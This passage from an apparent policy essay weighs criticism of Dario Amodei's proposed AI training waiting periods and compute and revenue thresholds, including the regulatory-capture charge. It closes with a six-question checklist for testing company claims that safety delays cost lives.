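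Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He also supports giving the government power to block training and releases. He expects its decisions to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

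Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is far harsher. He compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, 14-day waits will give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days, on the generous assumption that nothing advances during the waits. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long.

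Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. If disaster is that likely, he is right that an 84-day delay is a poor substitute for stopping. Someone who thinks the risk is already small will see the same delay differently, because it also postpones whatever good the later models would do. Amodei falls between them. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would convince him.

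### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics suspect Amodei of asking for too much regulation. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, while businesses with many small custom models can't.

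Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

The strength of the charge depends on who would have to comply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 40% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but that company would be exempt unless its research spending passed the threshold. For a company earning $500 million, the tests would take 4% of revenue.

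Sacks complained in October that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold for the number of operations, because cheaper computing will bring more companies over it every year. The financial thresholds would still protect startups if they stay in the final law. Exemptions also leave a gap, because people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

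Amodei may be sincere and still propose rules that help Anthropic. A company that opposes the rules on behalf of patients may also be sincere while serving its own interests, so checking the claims is more useful than checking the motives.

### A checklist for claims that delay costs lives

Suppose the triage company announces that an eight-week test will cost 80 lives. A hospital, a journalist or an official could ask six things.

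1. Who are the people who would benefit? The company should be able to name the patients, the condition and the exact system that the test would delay. "Patients" and "AI" are too vague to check.

2. How many of them would really get it? The figure of 80 assumes that every hospital uses the tool, so the company should say what uptake it expects and why.

3. Does the company apply the same standard of evidence to benefits and harms? If it dismisses a possible fault because no trial has shown one, it can't count lives saved that no trial has shown either.

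4. What result would stop the release? The company should write this down before testing starts, for example that it will hold the tool back if it ranks heart patients as less urgent than experienced nurses do in more than 1% of cases. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can't check that promise unless they know what would satisfy it.

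5. Has anyone outside the company checked? The reviewer needs to see what the company left out of its report, and must be free to publish an unwelcome finding. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Reviewers who work that closely with a company may come to share its outlook, so it helps if somebody else pays them and replaces them regularly.

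6. Will anyone compare the forecast with what happened? If the company runs the test and then releases the tool, its use in the following months will give a better estimate of how many people the wait harmed. A single release can't show whether a 10% chance of a fault was the right estimate, but a series can. If a company gave that figure for 20 tools and six turned out to be faulty, the chance of so many faults would be only about 1% if its estimates had been right, and a regulator should not accept the next one without asking how the company arrived at it.
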